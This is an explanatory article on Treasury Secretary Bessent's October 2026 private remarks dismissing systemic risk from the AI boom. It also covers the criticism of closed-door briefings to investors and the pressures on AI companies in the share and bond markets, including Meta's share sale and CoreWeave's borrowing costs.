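# Treasury Secretary Bessent's dismissal of AI bubble fears, October 2026

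## What did Bessent say, and what would a systemic problem be?

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told a closed investor conference in New York on 21 October 2026 that he saw no danger to the financial system in the artificial intelligence (AI) boom. Hedgeweek's *Bessent dismisses systemic AI risks at private hedge fund investor gathering* (2026) reported the next morning that he had said, "I don't see a systemic problem." Technology companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres and buy chips, and their shares were falling as investors began to doubt that the spending would be profitable.

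That spending raises two separate worries. AI companies may be worth less than investors have paid for them, and a fall in their value may damage banks, insurers and markets badly enough to hurt people who never owned a share. Overpriced shares can collapse without doing that wider damage, as they did after 2000. Bessent's quoted sentence is only about damage to the financial system, though some coverage presented it as a judgment on share prices too.

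### The interview

Bessent spoke at an annual conference that the bank JPMorgan Chase holds with Robin Hood, a New York anti-poverty charity founded by the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones. (A hedge fund is a private investment fund for institutions and the wealthy.) The charity's event page, *Investors Conference*, lists the venue as Spring Studios and advertises "investable insights and actionable ideas", with all ticket money going to the charity's work in the city. Hundreds of financial executives and investors attended. Journalists were not allowed in, which started a separate argument.

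Nir Bar Dea, chief executive of the hedge fund firm Bridgewater Associates, interviewed Bessent for 30 minutes, mostly about the US economy. They discussed AI in the last part of the conversation, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (Jinrongjie), whose *贝森特淡化AI泡沫风险* (2026) is the fullest follow-up report. Bessent's remarks on AI were brief.

Asked about AI, Bessent said he was good at judging whether a system was in trouble and saw no systemic trouble here. When the comparison with the internet bubble of the late 1990s came up, he replied that this was not Pets.com. That company sold pet supplies online, went public in February 2000, weeks before the market peaked, and closed later that year. 黃 (2026), in *AI投資燒出泡沫？*, a report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, calls Pets.com a classic case of speculative excess in technology shares.

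Bessent then said that the people running the AI companies, whom he called the cleverest in the world, believed in the technology. He said they had built the world's most profitable businesses and kept 99% of their net worth in them. The 99% is probably a figure of speech, since he gives no source for it in any of the accounts. In Hedgeweek's milder version, he pointed to the "substantial personal stakes" of founders and executives. His one criticism of the industry was that data-centre operators and AI companies had done a poor job of explaining to ordinary Americans what they stood to gain.

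Accounts differ on whether Bessent also said that day that AI will raise productivity, the amount a worker produces in an hour. Hedgeweek and 黃 both report that he repeated this forecast. 金融界 lists it among views he had already expressed in public, while *贝森特闭门会向华尔街放话*, 龙's report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, mentions only general optimism about the benefits to the United States. He certainly held the view. NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers* describes an earlier occasion when he held up the productivity gains of the dotcom years as a target for AI and asked, "Could we do at least that?" So he accepts the dotcom era as a model for growth but not for markets. These positions are consistent, because the internet did make businesses more productive even though people who bought internet shares at the top lost most of their money.

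All of this comes from a Financial Times article based on the accounts of three people who attended the interview. The other outlets worked from that article, so their agreement on the main quotation is not independent confirmation. No public transcript or recording has surfaced. According to 金融界, the Treasury complained to the newspaper about inaccurate journalism in general but disputed none of the quotations, and added that Bessent had said everything in public before. The main quotation is therefore probably accurate, but the reports give neither Bar Dea's exact question nor any explanation from Bessent of what he meant by "systemic".

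### The speaker and his office

Bessent spent most of his working life in hedge funds. According to *Secretary Scott Bessent*, a biography from the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US foreign aid agency, he ran the London office of Soros Fund Management from 1991 to 2000, later became the firm's chief investment officer, and founded his own fund, Key Square Capital Management, in 2015. He also taught economic history at Yale. He became Treasury Secretary in January 2025 (Hussein, 2025, *Billionaire hedge fund manager Scott Bessent confirmed as Treasury secretary*, Associated Press).

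Bessent has some basis for claiming to know a troubled system when he sees one. In 1992 he worked on the Soros fund's bet that Britain could not hold the pound at its fixed exchange rate, which made around a billion dollars. The bet relied on a judgement about a whole system: high interest rates would hurt British homeowners so much that the government would have to abandon the fixed rate. But a currency peg is a public promise, and anyone can look up the interest rates and reserves that support it. Much of the lending behind data centres is in private contracts, which are much harder for outsiders to inspect.

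As Treasury Secretary, Bessent chairs by law the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), the group of US financial regulators that watches for systemic risk (U.S. Code, *Financial Stability Oversight Council established*). Congress created the council in 2010 in response to the 2008 financial crisis, because some observers, including regulators, thought each agency had watched only its own area while risks built up between them. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council*, the council has ten voting and five nonvoting members, and under Bessent it is working long-term growth and economic security into its view of financial stability.

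When FSOC finds a threat, it generally recommends that the responsible agency act, since it is not itself a regulator. The Treasury Secretary still has considerable influence as chair. Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) notes that in practice the Secretary sets the agenda, and that many decisions cannot pass without the Secretary's vote. FSOC's legal remit covers threats from the failure of large financial firms, and also those "that could arise outside the financial services marketplace". A technology company with enough debt could fall under that wording.

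Bessent's job includes looking for systemic problems, and he can draw on information from regulators that no fund manager has. That gives some authority to his opinion that there isn't one. But his position also makes the opinion less informative than it sounds. A Treasury Secretary who told investors that the system was in danger might well set off the selling he was worried about, so he would offer much the same reassurance whether he was confident or nervous. Bessent also has a policy to defend. According to NOTUS, he has stressed that the main risk with AI is falling behind rival countries.

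### What makes a bubble, and what makes a crisis

A bubble is a rise in asset prices beyond what the assets' future earnings can justify, eventually followed by a fall. If a company will pay its owners $2 billion a year indefinitely and investors want a 5% return, the company is worth $40 billion, because 5% of $40 billion is $2 billion. If the market values it at $100 billion, the other $60 billion depends on profits that will never come. But nobody knows the company's future earnings in advance, and an investor who expects $5 billion a year would consider $100 billion a fair price.

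This is why well-informed people can keep disagreeing about whether a bubble exists until it bursts. In May 2026 James Mackintosh, a markets columnist at The Wall Street Journal, chaired a panel named after *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, Charles Kindleberger's history of financial disasters. He opened by saying that the consensus at the conference was that AI was not in a bubble (transcript, Milken Institute, *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, 2026).

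Systemic risk is the risk that losses in one part of finance stop the system from lending, processing payments and insuring, and so harm the whole economy. Large losses alone are not enough to cause this. The danger also depends heavily on whether the people who take the losses were using their own money.

Leverage, the use of borrowed money to buy assets, can turn a modest loss into a widespread one. Suppose an investor buys $100 of shares with savings and the shares fall by 80%. The investor loses $80 but owes nothing. If a financial firm instead buys $100 of assets with $97 of borrowed money and $3 of its own, a fall of only 4% wipes out its $3 and leaves it unable to repay its lenders in full. Lenders who suspect this will ask for their money back at once. The firm then has to sell assets quickly, which pushes prices down and puts other firms with similar assets in the same position.

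The dotcom crash, the collapse of internet and telecoms shares between 2000 and 2002, was mostly a loss of savings. The Nasdaq Composite, the US share index with the most technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value, and hundreds of internet companies closed. Shareholders bore most of the losses: households, pension funds, and employees who had taken part of their pay in stock. The United States had a short, mild recession in 2001, and its banks kept lending. Lenders to telecoms companies also took large losses, because those companies had borrowed heavily to lay cable for traffic that was slow to arrive, and several went bankrupt owing billions. The financial system could absorb the losses because they were widely spread and the banks had enough capital.

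US house prices fell by about 30% after 2006, much less than internet shares had. But the big Wall Street investment banks entered the decline with roughly $30 of assets for every dollar of their own capital, and they held large amounts of securities backed by mortgages. They had funded much of this with loans that had to be renewed every few days, or even overnight. When homeowners stopped paying, nobody could tell which firms held the worst of the losses, so lenders pulled back from all of them. The Congressional Research Service names Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG as firms whose distress deepened the crisis. None of the three was an ordinary deposit-taking bank. AIG had in effect insured mortgage securities against default and could not meet the claims. After Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008, a money market fund that had lent to it could not repay its own investors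 in full, and savers rushed to withdraw from similar funds. Those funds had been lending to ordinary companies for day-to-day expenses, so within days businesses with no connection to housing were struggling to borrow.

Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, drew the same contrast in an April 2012 speech. He argued that the fall in dotcom shares had destroyed at least as much paper wealth as the housing bust, so the size of the loss could not by itself explain the crisis. He attributed the difference to weaknesses in the financial system, such as heavy leverage and dependence on short-term loans, which turned mortgage losses into a panic.

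Official reassurance can be wrong, as Bernanke's was in March 2007, when he told Congress that the damage from subprime mortgages, the loans to riskier borrowers where the trouble began, seemed "likely to be contained". He had better information than almost anyone, but the leverage was already there, much of it in places that the Federal Reserve did not supervise. An official's failure to find a problem is some evidence that none exists, but how much depends on where the official was able to look.

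### Where AI fits, and what the denial left out

Where the AI boom falls between these two cases depends on who owes money to whom. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, very large technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta that run cloud data centres worldwide. As long as they pay for construction out of their own profits, disappointing returns will hurt their shareholders much as the 2000 crash hurt investors. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing power, are in a weaker position. They usually borrow heavily to buy chips, so a fall in rental prices can quickly become a problem for their creditors.

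Some of those creditors are in private credit, which consists of loans made by investment funds and insurers instead of banks and not traded on public markets. These lenders can absorb a loss if they have borrowed little themselves, but if they have borrowed a lot, or if banks have lent to them, the chain of debt begins to look like 2008. Rebecca Patterson and Sebastian Mallaby discuss roughly this question with the economist Torsten Sløk in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, which is about the borrowing rather than share prices.

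The headlines on Bessent's remarks were less careful about the difference between a bubble and systemic risk. In *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, a short item for the news site Semafor, Ruberry (2026) wrote in the opening sentence that Bessent had dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks. In Turkey, Oral (2026), in *Yapay zekâ balonu tartışmasına ABD'den yanıt*, likewise presented the remarks as an American answer to the bubble debate, though the article was about risks to the financial system. The headlines are partly justified, because Bessent plainly does not think there is a bubble and his Pets.com line was a reply to people who see one. But that line compared companies, and it is little guide to what would happen to lenders if the optimists turned out to be wrong. Similarly, a founder with 99% of a fortune in one company has shown sincere belief in it,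 but that belief does not protect the company's creditors if it proves mistaken.

"Markets go up and down," Bessent said in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in March, and what matters is that they stay "continuous and functioning". In his experience, people panic when they cannot find out what things are worth, because a market has closed or because of "the threat of gating", where a fund stops investors from withdrawing their money. He was talking about bond markets and the Strait of Hormuz, but Fortune treated the remark as a definition of systemic risk and applied it to AI shares.

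If Bessent had the same test in mind in October, his answer makes sense, because technology shares were falling but people could still buy and sell them at a known price. Even someone who thought the shares were worth half as much could have agreed that the market was working. The test has two weaknesses for AI. It detects a crisis only after it has started, and share and bond markets were still functioning well in early 2007. It also works best for assets that trade. A private loan to a data centre has no daily market price, so the first visible sign of trouble might be a fund limiting withdrawals, known as gating, which Bessent himself counts as a cause of panic.

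His denial also did not cover everything AI might do to finance. In June, Mueller (2026) reported in Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that advanced models had heightened banks' fears of an outage that would stop them from sending money, and that this threat had helped draw Bessent into AI policy. A breakdown in payments would be a systemic problem by any definition, and it could happen even with AI shares at a record high.

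## Why was a private speech to investors criticised?

Bessent gave his reassurance to a paying audience at a conference closed to reporters. Tickets started at $7,500, and 龙 reports that the top sponsorship package cost $100,000. The other speakers included Stanley Druckenmiller, a former colleague of Bessent's at Soros Fund Management, and Steve Cohen, founder of the hedge fund firm Point72.

Many people who attend this conference trade the kind of assets Bessent discussed. Robin Hood's 2025 agenda included an investor panel on AI, a session on private credit with executives from Ares Management and Blue Owl Capital, and six slots labelled "Best Idea" for fund managers. The organisers invited two journalists that year, from MSNBC and Bloomberg, but as on-stage interviewers.

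### How access can become an advantage

A Treasury Secretary learns of several kinds of decisions before investors do. The Treasury chooses how much government debt to sell as short-term bills and how much as long-term bonds, and news that more 30-year bonds are coming tends to lower their price. It also imposes sanctions, which can cut a foreign company off from the dollar overnight. The Secretary also influences financial regulation through FSOC and the administration's wider plans.

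An investor who hears of such a decision an hour early can trade at the old price before everyone else finds out. The gain comes at the expense of whoever took the other side of the trade without knowing about the decision.

This can happen even if the Secretary reveals nothing secret. Investors who already know his official position still watch for small changes in it, such as a question he answers at unusual length or a phrase he has stopped using. People in the room can notice these immediately, while everyone else has to wait for a second-hand account, which will probably leave out the tone.

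The host bank also benefits, whatever the Treasury Secretary says, because it can offer its clients access to him that its rivals may not be able to provide.

### The tariff remarks of April 2025

Bessent had already moved the market once with remarks at a private event, which JPMorgan held for its clients in Washington on 22 April 2025. The United States and China had by then raised their tariffs on each other's goods above 100%, and US shares had fallen sharply the day before.

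Bloomberg's *Bessent Sees China De-Escalation, Trump Says He’ll Play ‘Nice’* (2025) drew on accounts from people who attended the private speech. Bessent told them that the standoff with China amounted to a trade embargo, that neither side could sustain it, and that he expected it to ease very soon. Newsday (2025) also reported the speech, including his caution that formal talks had not begun.

Share prices jumped when the news got out. investingLive's *Bessent told people he sees de-escalation with China at JPMorgan private event* (2025) recorded a 35-point rise in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. The index stood a little above 5,200, so this was about 0.7%. An investor who bought $100 million of the index just before the report would have gained roughly $700,000. The index finished the day up 2.5%, and *Stock market rallies after Treasury Secretary Bessent tells a closed-door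 investor summit* (Schwartz, 2025) attributed the rally partly to the remarks.

None of these reports offers evidence that anyone in the audience traded on the remarks. Shares had been rising slowly all morning, and investingLive remarked on the "conspicuous" buying, but a rebound from the previous day's fall would have looked the same. Still, the audience had the opportunity, because the remarks were worth money and some people heard them before others did.

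The next day, the White House press secretary and Bessent said the United States was not about to cut tariffs on its own, and the rally eased, according to The New York Sun's *Wall Street Rejoices as White House Softens Tone on Trade War*. Investors had spent a day trading on a summary of a private talk, which Bessent then had to qualify in public. Three weeks later, the two countries suspended most of the new tariffs after talks in Geneva that Bessent helped lead, so he had given JPMorgan's clients an accurate forecast of an outcome he helped bring about.

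At the time, the economist Paul Krugman asked in *Cronyism, Capitulation and Utter Chaos*, "And what the hell was Scott Bessent doing briefing ..."

### Yellen's criticism and the replies

Eighteen months later, the most prominent critic was Janet Yellen, Bessent's predecessor as Treasury Secretary. According to Hedgeweek, she told the Financial Times that she had always made sure journalists could attend when she spoke, so that nobody would think some investors had privileged access to sensitive information. According to 龙, she added that chairing the Federal Reserve had made her especially alert to this risk.

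Yellen's objection is about who gets to listen, and neither account has her accusing Bessent of revealing a secret. As the Fed's vice chair, she led the group of officials that drafted the rules on outside contacts the Fed adopted in 2011. Fox Business' *New Fed rules clamp down on chatty officials* links those rules to a press report that consultants were using their access to officials to gather information for paying clients.

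Bessent's side gave three replies. Mike Davis, founder of the conservative legal group Article III Project, said that this was a charity event, not an investor conference, and that officials should be encouraged to attend such events. The ticket money does go to charity, but Robin Hood itself markets the event as an "Investors Conference", and donating the money doesn't change what ticket buyers learn there.

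The Treasury said the event had brought in more than $1 million for poverty relief. 龙 gives a total of nearly $72 million over 14 conferences, an average of about $5 million each, so the Treasury's figure may well be too low.

Robin Hood's chief communications officer, Kevin Thompson, replied that the conference had been closed to reporters for most of its history and had hosted other serving and former cabinet members and government advisers. This is a fair defence of the charity, which did not exclude reporters to suit Bessent, but a weaker one of Bessent himself, because Yellen's account of her own practice implies that a Treasury Secretary can refuse to speak unless journalists are present.

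The Treasury's main reply was that Bessent had said it all in public before. Its spokesperson added that he had 35 years' experience in finance and knew very well what "material non-public information" was. (The term comes from securities law. It means information that a reasonable investor would think important and that the public does not have.)

The Treasury's complaint about inaccurate journalism was part of an older quarrel with the press. A month earlier, Tani (2026) reported in *Inside the US Treasury secretary’s tense relationship with financial media* that Bessent kept a blacklist of news organisations that started with Bloomberg, which broke the story of the April 2025 speech. When a Treasury Secretary avoids the financial press but still talks to financiers in private, other investors have fewer ways to learn what he thinks.

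### The rules on private contact with investors

龙 reports that no rule stops a Treasury Secretary from addressing a large private group of market participants without reporters present. The main legal texts support this, though they limit what he may say there.

The Federal Reserve has the strictest standard. Its *FOMC Policy on External Communications of Committee Participants* (2026) binds the members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, and the other regional Fed presidents who take part in its meetings. They must avoid, as far as possible, sharing their personal views on monetary policy with anyone who could profit from them, unless they have already expressed those views in public. They must also try not to give any profit-making organisation a "prestige advantage over its competitors", and must think carefully before accepting an invitation to a meeting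 closed to the public and the media.

In the policy's worked examples, a speech on monetary policy is generally acceptable at a widely attended event if a non-profit body organises it, the press attends and nobody is raising funds. A private meeting to discuss monetary policy with selected clients of a profit-making firm is not acceptable.

If a Fed official had given a talk on interest rates at the October conference, it would not have matched the Fed's example of an acceptable talk, because the press was absent and the event was a fundraiser. The talk would not automatically have broken the policy, since the examples are only a guide. But Bessent's defenders offer the fundraising as an excuse, when the Fed counts it against an event. The April 2025 speech very closely resembles the example that the Fed rules out, except that it was about tariffs instead of interest rates.

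None of this binds the Treasury. Bessent is a political appointee whose job includes explaining and defending the administration's policy, whereas Fed officials have a reputation for independence to protect. The Treasury also has good reasons to meet investors privately. It has to sell them trillions of dollars of debt, and it regularly asks a committee of bankers and fund managers how best to do so. The Fed allows its own officials to hold such meetings, as long as they are there to gather information and don't reveal views on monetary policy that they haven't already made public.

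The law that does cover Bessent is mostly about using information for gain. The US *STOCK Act* (2012) confirmed that insider-trading law applies to executive branch employees, and that they owe the government and its citizens a duty of trust over material non-public information they acquire through their jobs. It also told the government's ethics office to make clear that they may not use non-public information for private profit. The Congressional Research Service's *The STOCK Act, Insider Trading, and Public Financial Reporting by Federal Officials* states that no federal official is exempt from insider-trading law.

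An official who talks to investors but does not trade can still break the executive branch's ethics standards, which are older than the STOCK Act, according to the legal site JD Supra. The standards forbid officials to let others profit from the improper use of non-public information, including through advice or unauthorised disclosure. Bessent could have broken that rule if he had told the investors about an unannounced bond sale. Insider-trading law would be harder to apply, because courts generally require that the person who passes on a tip benefits personally from doing so.

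In the STOCK Act, Congress ordered a study of the trade in "political intelligence" but did not ban it. The act defines the term as information that someone gets directly from an official or a member of Congress and then supplies, for payment, to a client who will use it to invest.

The finance chief of even a small listed company has a stricter duty to inform all investors equally than the Treasury Secretary does. Under Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000, a listed company that deliberately gives material non-public information to investors or analysts must give it to the public at the same time. If it does so by accident, it must publish the information promptly, normally within 24 hours. The rule covers companies that have to register their securities or file reports with the commission. The US government, the world's largest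 borrower, does neither, so it is exempt.

### Can an old opinion be news?

If the Treasury is right that Bessent had said all of this publicly before, he broke none of these rules. He would also have met the Fed's condition on personal views, which exempts views already expressed in public. His optimism about AI was well known. But he repeated it while technology shares were falling, and an investor could reasonably want to know whether the fall had changed his mind.

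An investor could learn little from hearing the Secretary repeat an old reassurance, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the investor thinks there is a 20% chance that the Treasury has privately become worried about AI. Suppose also that a calm Secretary would repeat the reassurance 95% of the time, and a worried one, to avoid starting a panic, would repeat it 80% of the time. Hearing it would then lower the investor's estimate only from 20% to about 17%. If the Secretary had hesitated or changed the subject, the estimate would have risen to 50%.

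So an attendee probably learned little from what Bessent said about AI. The ticket was valuable mainly because he might have said something else, which the people in the room would have heard first. The Treasury's defence does not address this, because it rests on how the meeting turned out, which nobody could be sure of when the tickets went on sale.

The market's behaviour fits this reading. Ruberry reported that the global sell-off in technology shares continued into the next day, after the remarks had become public. Any attendee who bought technology shares because of Bessent's confidence probably lost money at first. In April 2025, by contrast, he was forecasting a policy that he would help to decide, and hearing that early is far more valuable than hearing his opinion of an industry.

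The Treasury's claim also covers the whole 30 minutes, and most of the interview was about the US economy, on which a Treasury Secretary has much more inside knowledge than on AI. The published accounts include little of that part. The Treasury could settle the matter by releasing a recording or a transcript. Without one, outsiders can check only a handful of quotations about AI against the public record.

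## What was worrying investors in the autumn of 2026?

In the autumn of 2026, investors were worried about rising interest rates and the growing amount of outside money that companies needed to build AI data centres. Higher rates make borrowing for a data centre more expensive and reduce what its distant profits are worth today.

The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September, its first increase in three years, according to Wallstreetcn. War with Iran had pushed up oil prices and the US economy was growing strongly, so investors expected inflation to stay high.

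The Fed's rate is for very short loans, so the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds matters more to anyone financing a data centre. Lenders start from what they could safely earn from the government and add a margin for risk. Choe (2026) reported in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* that this yield briefly reached 5% on 14 September. A month later it briefly passed 5.30%. According to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, many investors thought AI companies were helping to push it up by selling so many bonds of their own.

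Rising yields hurt shares most when the companies' profits are expected far in the future. If investors want a return of 4% a year, $100 of profit expected in ten years is worth about $68 today. If they want 5%, it is worth about $61, a drop of 9%. The same change lowers the present value of a profit due next year by only about 1%.

### Two bad days in October

The first sharp fall of the autumn in AI shares came after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a deliberate worldwide slowdown in AI development on safety grounds, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea. Interest rates had little to do with the fall. On Monday 14 September the chip designer Nvidia lost 3.4%, and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7% in Tokyo. Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably wait until the next year to sell shares to the public, which would delay a possible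 windfall for SoftBank. But the S&P 500 fell only 0.5%, and more of its shares rose than fell.

US shares then climbed to a record high in early October. On 14 October official figures showed that inflation had sped up, and investors raised their bets that the Fed would raise interest rates again. The S&P 500 lost 1.1% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.9%, with AI shares dragging the market down most, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). An index of chip makers fell for the sixth day running. Several companies had postponed their stock market listings, including Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator in which Nvidia has invested, according to Phillips and Peck's *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (2026).

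Bessent gave his speech a week later. Ruberry describes a global sell-off in technology shares that was already under way, but the main New York indexes had been recovering. Calculated from the weekly figures in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026), the S&P 500's close on 21 October was about 1.3% above its level of the previous Friday, and the Nasdaq's was about 2.2% above. Bessent therefore spoke between two bad days for the market, the worse of which was the day after his speech.

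On 22 October the Nasdaq fell by 2.6% and the S&P 500 by 1.2%. Meta lost about 7%, SpaceX more than 9% and CoreWeave more than 10%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026). Chip makers fell by nearly 6% on average, though some of that had separate causes. Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, lost almost 12% after warning that supply problems would delay its shipments. Paul Nolte, a strategist at the investment firm Murphy & Sylvest, told Xinhua that investors were starting to see "some holes in the AI story".

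Yet most US shares rose that day. Investors also bought government bonds for safety, and the ten-year yield fell to 4.957%, its largest one-day drop of the year. On 23 October the S&P 500 lost another 0.5%, though technology shares steadied somewhat. The Straits Times' *Wall Street closes lower to end rocky week* (2026) also mentions weaker consumer sentiment. Even after Thursday's sell-off, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were up about 12% for the year. Investors were selling one industry after a long rise and moving the money elsewhere.

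### Meta's cash runs short of its spending

Meta's results for July to September did much to set off the selling on 22 October. Revenue rose 26% from a year earlier to $64.6 billion, more than analysts had forecast. But *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that capital expenditure was $34.9 billion, more than half of revenue.

Meta's operations brought in an implied $32.8 billion or so in three months, but that did not cover its building programme, and free cash flow was minus $2.12 billion. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the AI build-out has had a similar effect on other hyperscalers. Meta also raised the low end of its 2026 capital expenditure forecast to $135 billion and declined to give a figure for 2027.

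Meta had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a shortfall of that size for nearly ten years, but shareholders were worried that the shortfall would grow. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) cites a company filing in which Meta mentioned that it might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Meta could borrow the money, which would add interest and risk, or sell new shares, which would leave each existing shareholder with a smaller part of the company.

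On 26 October Meta chose to raise money by selling shares. It offered $22.5 billion of ordinary shares, along with preferred shares that convert into ordinary ones later. The two offerings totalled about $35 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026). By 28 October Meta had increased the ordinary share offering to $25 billion, at $625 a share.

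Meta used a forward sale, so it did not receive that $25 billion straight away. In a forward sale, banks borrow existing shares and sell them to investors at once, and the company hands over new shares and gets its cash later. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) gives November 2027 as the deadline.

Some headlines used a much bigger number. *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) included about $60 billion of new non-voting shares, which let Meta raise money without weakening the control of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. But Meta had not agreed terms for those sales and did not expect them to start before 2027, according to *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (EconoTimes, 2026).

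The share sale is better news for financial stability than the cash flow that led to it, because if the data centres earn too little, investors who paid $625 a share will bear the loss instead of lenders.

### CoreWeave's bonds

CoreWeave had much less financial flexibility. It owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September and expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion for 2026. It planned capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion that year, nearly three times its expected revenue, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026).

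CoreWeave raises money to cover the difference in several ways. The parent company sells unsecured bonds, which give buyers a general promise of repayment but no claim on particular chips or contracts. These are junk bonds, which means rating agencies see a substantial risk of default. CoreWeave also takes out loans against its customer contracts, which give lenders a claim on what those customers pay. Between July and September it closed a $2.6 billion loan and sold about $4.2 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that holders can exchange for shares. It also set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares.

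On 14 October the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2032 rose above 15%, and the company's shares fell by about 15.5%, their worst day since February. Another of its bonds briefly yielded more than 16% that week, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026), and the shares lost over 25% in the five trading days to 16 October. At the end of the month Cailian Press reported a fall of about 25% over a month, a period that overlaps with those five days.

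Phillips and Peck could not find a clear trigger for the selling, though they thought the rise in government yields might have contributed. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told staff in a memo that there would be times when "the market misunderstands and acts irrationally". But John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the data firm PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors disliked speculative borrowing that companies would later have to refinance at "punishingly high rates".

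### What a 15% yield costs a borrower

When a bond's yield jumps, the company that issued it pays nothing extra at first. For example, a bond with five years left might pay $9 a year and return $100 at the end. Someone who buys it for $100 earns 9% a year. If worried holders sell until the price drops to about $80, the next buyer earns about 15% a year, because they get the same payments plus a gain of about $20 at the end. The sellers have lost money, but the company still pays $9 a year.

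The higher yield raises the company's interest bill only as old loans fall due and it replaces them. Suppose a neocloud has $8 billion of debt and $1.1 billion a year of operating cash to pay the interest. At 9% it owes $720 million a year, which it can pay comfortably. Once it has refinanced all of its debt at 15%, it owes $1.2 billion a year, more than its operating cash.

| Debt refinanced at 15% | Yearly interest | Cash left from $1.1 billion |
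|---|---|---|
| None | $720 million | $380 million |
| $2 billion | $840 million | $260 million |
| $4 billion | $960 million | $140 million |
| $6 billion | $1.08 billion | $20 million |
| All $8 billion | $1.2 billion | $100 million short |

This company could refinance more than three-quarters of its debt at 15% before the interest exceeded its cash. If its loans fall due over many years, it has time for yields to fall or revenue to grow. In the meantime, though, it would have less and less to spend on new chips, and any new borrowing would make the shortfall come sooner.

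A refusal to lend would be much worse for the company than a high rate. If $2 billion of debt fell due and no lender would refinance it, the company would have to repay it all from $1.1 billion of operating cash. It could default within a year while paying only 9% interest on its debt.

CoreWeave's accounts show the same delay. It paid $846 million in interest between July and September, an annual rate of about $3.4 billion, or roughly 7% of its debt at the end of September. The 15% in the headlines was the interest rate on new unsecured borrowing, and CoreWeave was still paying far less on the rest of its debt.

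### Musk's warning about the smaller companies

On 25 October Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that more than 200 neoclouds faced "guppy-level death" and consolidation. His reason was that lenders had largely stopped funding companies without substantial income outside AI data centres, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk predicts mass extinction for AI cloud companies*. Neocloud shares fell the next morning before the US market opened, as Reuters reported in *Musk’s warning hits neocloud stocks as debt concerns mount* (2026).

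Musk had an interest in the matter. SpaceX has a large AI business and was raising $40 billion, partly to buy more AI chips, as Woollacott (2026) noted in *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns*. It therefore competes with neoclouds for chips and finance, and would gain if lenders became more cautious about its smaller rivals. But because he was raising money himself, Musk probably had a good idea of what lenders were thinking.

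CoreWeave's experience supports a weaker version of Musk's claim. Lenders were still dealing with it, but they wanted either a very high rate or a claim on its contracts. Smaller neoclouds may have no contracts good enough to offer, and for them an unaffordable rate is little different from a refusal. Bessent, asked about AI debt three days later, replied that neoclouds were only a small part of the industry. He and Musk could both be right, since 200 small companies could fail without owing enough to endanger the system.

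### From the Fed's pause to late November

The Fed left its rate unchanged on 28 October, as most investors had expected, but this gave borrowers little relief. The ten-year yield was back above 5%, and traders in interest-rate futures generally expected the Fed to raise its rate again at its December meeting.

Shares had risen earlier that week, but on 30 October they fell sharply again as worries about AI came back (dpa-AFX, *U.S. Stocks Move Sharply Lower As AI Concerns Resurface*, 2026). On 2 November the S&P 500 lost another 0.5%, although most stocks on Wall Street rose, according to Choe's *More drops for AI and tech stocks overshadow gains*.

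CoreWeave's next results, on 10 November, ended the slide in its shares, at least for a time (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). Revenue for the quarter was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier. Customers had signed contracts for $132.5 billion of future work, up from $104 billion in June.

Pessimists could also point to the same results. CoreWeave's net loss had grown from $110 million to $709 million. Its operating income, the profit before interest and tax, was $207 million, about a quarter of its interest bill. This comparison is harsher than the one in the table because operating income deducts a charge for the ageing of chips that CoreWeave had already paid for. But chips wear out or become obsolete, and the company will have to replace them to keep its customers. Dina quotes an analyst who called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged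 business".

Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's finance chief, said the company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt from the parent company through 2027 "at current yields". It planned a new loan secured by customer contracts instead, and early talks suggested a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half what its junk bonds were paying. It also expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers within three months.

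CoreWeave avoided the 15% rate by raising money elsewhere. This is sensible, but it shifts some of the risk to existing bondholders. If the company fails, the lenders with a claim on the contracts will take their share of customers' payments first, and the unsecured bondholders will divide what remains. Customers who have paid in advance might also never receive their computing power.

AI shares were still unsettled in late November. On 25 November, the US stock market recovered most of a steep early loss after the selling of AI shares eased, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

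### What shares and bonds were measuring

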